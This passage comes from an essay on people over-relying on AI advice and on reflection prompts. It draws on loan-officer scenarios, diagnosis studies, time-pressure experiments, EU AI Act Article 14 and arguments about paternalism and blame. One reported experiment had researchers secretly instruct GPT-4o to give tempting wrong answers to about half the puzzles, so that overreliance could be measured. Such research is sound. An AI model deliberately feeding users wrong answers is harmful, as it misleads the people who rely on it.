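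The results have been mixed. Fischer and colleagues cite studies in which reflection made diagnoses more accurate, but *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found no such improvement. *Cardiac examination and the effect of dual-processing instruction in a cardiopulmonary simulator* describes three randomised experiments with experienced, intermediate and novice trainees. Some received instruction based on the two kinds of thinking while they learned to examine a simulated patient's heart. In all three experiments, the instruction made no difference to how likely trainees thought the correct diagnosis was. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found no strong evidence that pointing out error-prone situations and giving doctors tools against bias reduces their mistakes.

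Part of the disagreement is about why doctors make mistakes. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* attributes mistakes more to biases than to gaps in medical knowledge, which is also the premise of the case for cognitive forcing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that gaps in knowledge matter about as much as biases, and that measures aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits.

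As in lending, reflection helps only someone who already knows something relevant. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong in 40 of 100 cases, and she knows enough to correct 28 of them. If reflection leads her to correct a quarter of those 28, she gains seven right diagnoses. If it also makes her abandon one in 20 of her 60 right diagnoses, she loses three, for a net gain of four. Now suppose a student is wrong in 60 of the 100 cases and knows enough to correct only eight. At the same rates, he gains two right diagnoses and loses two, for no net gain.

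*10 tips for clinical educators* describes a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group. This may be because the researchers had built common biases into all five cases, which gave the students something to correct by reflecting, and because students near the end of their training probably knew much of the medicine involved. Real cases may not invite these biases, or may be hard because the doctor lacks knowledge. The study was also a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

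The cardiac experiments complicate this account slightly, because the only hint of a benefit was among novices, for whom the instruction may have reduced the harm from a bias against the correct diagnosis. But the novices had just been taught how to do the examination, so they may have known enough for reflection to help. To settle this, researchers would have to test what people know before asking them to reflect.

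Some medical reflection is also more about the patient than the doctor. In the study Miller cites, the trainee anaesthetists who did best were testing an early diagnosis, which they could do without knowing how they had arrived at it. When doctors lack knowledge, the AI may be better able to help by providing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* predicts that AI support will be most useful when it gives doctors relevant knowledge and helps them tell competing diagnoses apart, but found no study that tested this directly.

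### Whether people can find their own biases

People may not notice that a bias has affected them, even if they have the necessary knowledge. In Ma and colleagues' second study, people who received no remedy had the worst-calibrated self-confidence, yet they considered it more appropriate than people in the think-the-opposite and feedback groups considered theirs.

Suppose the loan officer sees the software's recommendation to refuse, agrees with it, and then wonders whether it influenced her. To find out, she would need to know what she would have decided without it, which she can't observe. If she had recorded a decision before seeing the recommendation, she could compare it with her final one, even if she isn't good at introspection.

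Other biases show up only across many decisions. For example, the officer might refuse 30 of 100 self-employed applicants but only 20 of 100 employees with similar finances. Each refusal may look reasonable, even after an honest review. Counting the refusals would reveal the difference, but to judge whether it was justified, the bank would need to know how often each group repaid.

Introspection can work better when people have a record of what they did. After the search sessions, Singh and colleagues replayed recordings to the students and asked what they had been thinking. One student who had received no prompts said that Perplexity's answers had matched the student's existing assumptions, so they hadn't seemed likely to be wrong. The student could describe this bias afterwards but hadn't challenged it during the search.

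Records also have limits. If the officer has been right about 14 of 20 self-employed applicants, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. After 100 applicants, the margin of error would still be about nine points either way. The officer can reflect immediately, and doing so can help her remember a fact that no record contains, such as the loan applicant's disputed phone bill. Reflection is probably better for recalling forgotten knowledge than for detecting a bias.

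### How to test self-examination by itself

A good experiment would keep everything the same except what people think about. Participants could be loan officers, whom the researchers would first test on what they know about lending. For each application, every officer would make a decision, see the software's recommendation and reasons, spend 30 seconds writing an answer to one question, and then decide again. The researchers would randomly assign the question:

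1. "What does the form say about this applicant's income?"
2. "What is the software taking for granted about this applicant?"
3. "What are you taking for granted about this applicant?"

The first question takes as long to answer as the other two but invites little criticism. Comparing it with the second would show what officers gain from examining the software's reasoning. Comparing the second with the third would show whether examining their own reasoning helps more. A fourth group could answer the third question with a record of their past decisions on similar applicants, to test whether self-examination needs outside evidence.

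Only half of each group should rate their confidence, since doing so also prompts people to think about themselves. The researchers could use the ratings to measure resolution, and compare the two halves to check whether rating confidence changes people's decisions.

The main outcome should be how often officers adopt the software's answer when it differs from their own, with right and wrong advice counted separately. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) uses this measure to compare people with high and low self-confidence. Counting them separately would show whether a question improved officers' judgement or only made them doubt themselves.

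The experiment would have to be large. If officers' rates of accepting wrong advice had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the researchers would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference. With about 60 per group, as in Ma and colleagues' third study, they could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. That might be enough to tell whether asking a question works better than asking none, but two good questions would probably differ by less.

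## What reflection costs, who gains from it and who should bear the burden

If a question on the loan officer's screen takes 30 seconds to answer and she handles 50 applications a day, it takes up 25 minutes of her day. The bank can accept fewer decisions from her or expect her to rush the rest of her work. So even a prompt that improves her judgement has to improve it enough to justify the time, and whoever bears the burden may not be the one who benefits.

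### Time, effort and dislike

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how much longer people take when they have to decide before seeing an AI's advice. Participants played doctors and solved a logic puzzle for each sick alien to choose its medicines. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen.

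| | Time per puzzle | Right answers | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice shown immediately | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| No timers, own decision first | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Timers, advice shown immediately | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Timers, own decision first | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

Without timers, deciding before seeing the advice took hardly any extra time, perhaps because people who saw the advice immediately still worked through the puzzle. With timers, it took a third longer. Overreliance fell by 15 points, but accuracy didn't clearly improve.

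At the speeds in the bottom two rows, someone who saw the advice immediately would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, 22 of them correctly. Someone who made a decision before seeing the advice would treat about 22, 17 of them correctly. Deciding first therefore leads to about two fewer mistakes but leaves about seven more patients waiting. A hospital might reasonably prefer either, depending on how much harm a wrong medicine does compared with a delay.

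People may also resent the extra work. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Dislike matters if users can dismiss the prompt or type anything to get past it, though it doesn't show that the prompt has failed. Some questions may be less of a burden, since Ghosh and colleagues found no sign that questions about an AI's plan increased people's overall workload.

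### People who enjoy thinking

Psychologists use a short questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", which is how much a person tends to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it helped those with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one. This raises a fairness problem, because people with a high need for cognition generally did better at the task anyway.

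Later evidence is mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications, most of them with an AI's help. Among those who saw explanations, need for cognition made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.78) or mental load (p = 0.47). This suggests that ordinary explanations may serve people with high and low need for cognition about equally. The study didn't test whether the same is true of prompts to reflect, since nobody had to make their own decision first, wait or answer a question about their reasoning.

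Cau and Spano suspect that the difference appears mainly when people have to open an explanation themselves or decide before seeing the AI's advice. They describe a study of music recommendation software in which explanations that users had to open made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. A follow-up study in which the explanations were always visible found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived them.

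An optional "help me reflect" button might therefore appeal mostly to people who already like to reflect. Making the prompt compulsory wouldn't necessarily solve this, since two of the three designs by Buçinca and colleagues were compulsory.

### People who often over-rely

A bank could instead reserve prompts for the people who need them. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into two halves by how often they followed wrong advice. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten.

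People who over-relied less on the AI did better with it than the AI did alone or than people did without it, while those who over-relied more mostly didn't. This is partly true by definition, because over-relying means following wrong advice, which is a mistake. However, a similar pattern appeared when the researchers classified people by their reliance in the first half of the session and measured their accuracy in the second.

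On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers got 55 per cent right when they saw the advice immediately and 70 per cent when they decided first. The other participants were about as accurate either way and worked faster when they saw the advice immediately. Making everyone decide first would therefore have slowed the others for little benefit. The comparison was exploratory, though, and probably rested on about two dozen over-reliers.

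Swaroop and colleagues found only a marginal link between over-relying and a low need for cognition. The reported correlation of −0.31 should have been clearly significant in a group of that size, so either it or the p-value of 0.10 seems to be wrong. Their follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), found a significant link. Over-reliers in that study also reported putting in less effort, feeling less pressure and having less choice about doing the task.

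The follow-up used puzzles with deliberately wrong advice to identify over-reliers, the participants who relied too heavily on the AI. Two such puzzles were enough to predict with over 90 per cent accuracy who would over-rely afterwards. The researchers adapted the help to each person. For example, they planned to withhold the AI's recommendation from over-reliers when the AI was uncertain. Over-reliers were more accurate with this personalised help than with the alternatives, while the other participants did about equally well with every type of help.

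These results suggest that some people rely too much on AI because they aren't trying very hard. If so, asking them to reflect on their own reasoning requires more of the effort they are least willing to make, whereas withholding a doubtful recommendation leaves them with no answer to copy. However, the low effort could also be a result of relying on the AI, since people who follow its advice have less to do.

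The researchers also warn that over-relying may depend on the task and on how someone feels that day. A bank that labelled an officer an over-relier after one morning's work could be wrong about her by the next week. The bank would also have to test her on old applications whose outcomes it already knew, because a deliberately wrong recommendation about a current applicant could lead to a wrongful refusal.

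Other researchers adapt the help from moment to moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that forced pauses reduced overreliance when the software timed them according to how much users trusted the AI. Harvard's engineering school describes work by Buçinca and Gajos in which software learned which kind of help to offer. In many cases, people using it outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Such systems could spare the loan officer most interruptions, but she would have to let the software continually assess her.

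### Cognitive surrender

If people over-rely on AI because they don't try, paying them for correct answers might help more than asking them to reflect. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, one of three on "cognitive surrender", its term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask GPT-4o for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

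In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 46 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to AI got 71 per cent right when the AI's answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time.

That last figure overstates the AI's influence. The wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants would have made the same mistake without the AI. Others may have thought about the answer and found it convincing, rather than surrendering to it.

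Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent. Some of this increase was justified, because people with access got about 51 per cent right overall, five points more than people without it. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy.

### Motivation and awareness

In the third experiment, 450 people solved similar puzzles. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

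| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on a puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right advice followed, after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected, after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Shimabukuro, in an essay written with the help of an AI, credits financial incentives with raising the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. The figures match Shaw and Nave's paper, but everyone in the experiment who could earn the bonus also received feedback, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

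The feedback may have worked by making people aware that they, or the AI, were often wrong, or the bonus may have made them willing to check. Separate studies support each explanation. Jones and colleagues found that people who saw the right answers became much harder for a consistently wrong AI to persuade, and Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance with larger bonuses. An experiment that gave some people only the bonus and others only the feedback could compare the two.

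The results show that people can reject more wrong advice without a prompt to examine their own reasoning. Participants also followed right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of the AI. But they improved by 22 points on the puzzle without AI and by 15 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from trying harder at the puzzles.

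Even with the bonus and feedback, when people asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they accepted it 58 per cent of the time. Perhaps 20 cents was too little to make them check. Or they may have checked and still missed the mistake, in which case a larger bonus wouldn't help. A reflection prompt would be useful here only if it helped them notice something they would miss with extra effort alone.

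Across the three experiments, wrong answers from the AI did somewhat less harm to people with a high need for cognition. Trust in the AI was much more strongly associated with this harm, and more trusting people did worse when the AI was wrong. The results for need for cognition also varied. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition consulted the AI less often, but those who did consult it weren't clearly better at rejecting its mistakes.

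### Whether the effects last

No study seems to show that prompts still improve people's judgement of AI advice after weeks of use. The alien experiments lasted 20 minutes, and Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot of a single period of exposure. Tankelevitch and colleagues hope that reflection will become a habit, but users could just as easily get into the habit of clicking past the prompts.

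In the first alien experiment, people who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after the timers were gone, which shows that habits can form quickly. If an afternoon of prompts to reflect had a similar effect, the loan officer might need fewer of them the next day. To find out, researchers would have to follow officers for months, remove the prompts for some of them, and check whether their decisions got worse.

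A very accurate AI may make it especially hard for users to stay alert to its mistakes. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate spent less time, clicked less and made worse decisions than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate.

### What Article 14 requires

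The European Union's AI Act appears to support prompting people to examine their own judgement. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses a person's creditworthiness. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it.

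The article therefore places the duty mainly on the company that supplies the software, and does not require the loan officer to stay aware of her biases. It doesn't mention reflection prompts, and a company might try to comply by providing training, warnings or a clearer display. It also covers only overreliance, although a measure that reduces overreliance can make decisions worse by leading people to reject good advice.

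These rules don't apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for credit assessment in August 2026, but an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Knowing that people tend to over-rely on software may not be enough. An officer who knows only this is in much the same position as Anna, the imaginary officer who knew that three of her ten decisions were wrong but not which ones. Buijsman also describes an experiment with business consultants in which brief training on how best to use GPT-4 seems to have backfired. On a task that GPT-4 did poorly, trained users performed 29 per cent worse than consultants working without AI, and untrained users performed 16 per cent worse.

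### Giving reasons for a decision

The best moral argument for making professionals reflect is that other people have to live with their decisions. An applicant turned down by a bank may want to know why, correct a mistake or improve his chances next time. Buijsman collects several philosophers' versions of this argument. Vredenburgh (2022), for example, holds that people need explanations to represent their own interests when they plan how to meet a system's rules and when they hold others to account.

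Some philosophers and medical ethicists reply that a sufficiently reliable AI needs no explanation. Doctors already use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and insisting on explanations could mean using a less accurate system and harming more patients. Buijsman's answer also appeals partly to outcomes. An accurate AI can still lead to wrong decisions if the person making them relies on it badly. Explanations also help people find and correct mistakes, so a system without explanations may produce worse results over time.

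A reflection prompt could help the officer give reasons of her own. If she writes down her view of an application before she sees the software's recommendation, she can tell the applicant more than that the computer advised against him. But people can invent good reasons for a decision they made on other grounds. Someone who has to write a justification 50 times a day may soon start pasting in the same sentence, and the bank would then have a record of reasons that played no part in its decisions.

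### Paternalism

A prompt is paternalistic if it interferes with people for their own good without their agreement. A person who asks a chatbot for a holiday plan may knowingly risk mistakes in the plan to save time. If the chatbot makes her list her assumptions first, it overrides a reasonable choice about her own affairs. It might also weaken confidence that was justified.

This objection is weaker for the loan officer. Her mistakes can harm applicants and the bank, so the bank can ask her to take care, just as a hospital can require a surgeon to use a checklist. She can still object that a particular question wastes her time. The bank should then be able to show that the question improves decisions, because if it doesn't, protecting applicants is no reason to ask it.

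Designers could make prompts optional, but the people who most need them may be the least likely to use them, because people who overestimate their judgement see little reason to question it. As a compromise, designers could let users turn prompts off for decisions that affect only themselves, but keep them for a few decisions that could seriously harm someone else.

### Who gets the blame

Prompts can also make it easier to blame a user for a poor system. Elish (2019) describes this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure even though she had little control over the automated system, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where blame fell on the operators although the control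 room had given them confusing information.

Suppose the loan software treats a paid debt as unpaid and recommends refusal. The officer sees the question "What are you taking for granted?", types "nothing" and refuses the loan. The bank now has a record that it asked her to think again. The record makes her look careless, but it doesn't show that she had 20 more files to finish that afternoon or that the software gave her no way to notice the mistake.

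In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies justify using faulty algorithms. Harvard SEAS raises a similar concern about the AI Act and other frameworks, which are based on the implicit assumption that adding a human decision-maker will reduce errors.

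Defenders of prompts can reply that the officer would still be blamed without the question, since her name would be on the refusal, and she would have had even less help in avoiding it. This is a fair point if the prompt works. A prompt that doesn't work gives her no protection and adds to the evidence against her.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then have a say. A bank could apply part of this to prompts by testing them first and lowering officers' targets to allow for the time the prompts take. It could also use the officers' answers to improve the software. If 15 officers write that the software misreads paid debts, the bank should fix that error instead of reminding other officers to be careful.

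### Work other than checking

Buijsman would rather avoid giving people the job of checking an AI's decisions. He argues that what matters is whether someone can explain the final decision, which may be possible even if nobody can explain the AI. He therefore recommends against systems whose output is the same as the decision a person has to make, or very close to it, and gives three examples of other roles:

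- **Sepsis.** An AI suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce a doctor's uncertainty. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she knows how to interpret.
- **Breast screening.** One radiologist and one AI examine each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspects cancer, the patient has further tests.
- **Insurance claims.** An AI automatically approves claims that score above a threshold. An employee decides the rest without the AI's help and can explain every rejection.

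In all three, people do their own task instead of approving or correcting an AI's answer. The radiologist can't over-rely on a result she hasn't seen. The doctor in the sepsis example has less protection, because she may not think of a diagnosis that the AI left out, just as people overlooked the steps missing from Colombatto and colleagues' event plans.

The bank could copy the insurer by letting the software approve the safest applications and sending the others to the officer without a recommendation. She would then have her own reasons for every refusal. But a mistaken approval can hurt a borrower who can't afford the repayments, whereas a claimant rarely suffers from an insurance payment he wasn't due. The officer would also lose the software's advice on the harder applications. If that advice is better than her own judgment, some applicants would get worse decisions, although she could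 explain them.

The new arrangement would not correct her own biases either. If she refuses self-employed applicants too often, she can do so just as easily without a recommendation on the screen. She might still benefit from a question about her assumptions or, better, a record of how similar borrowers had repaid, but the purpose would be to improve her judgement of applicants, not of the AI.
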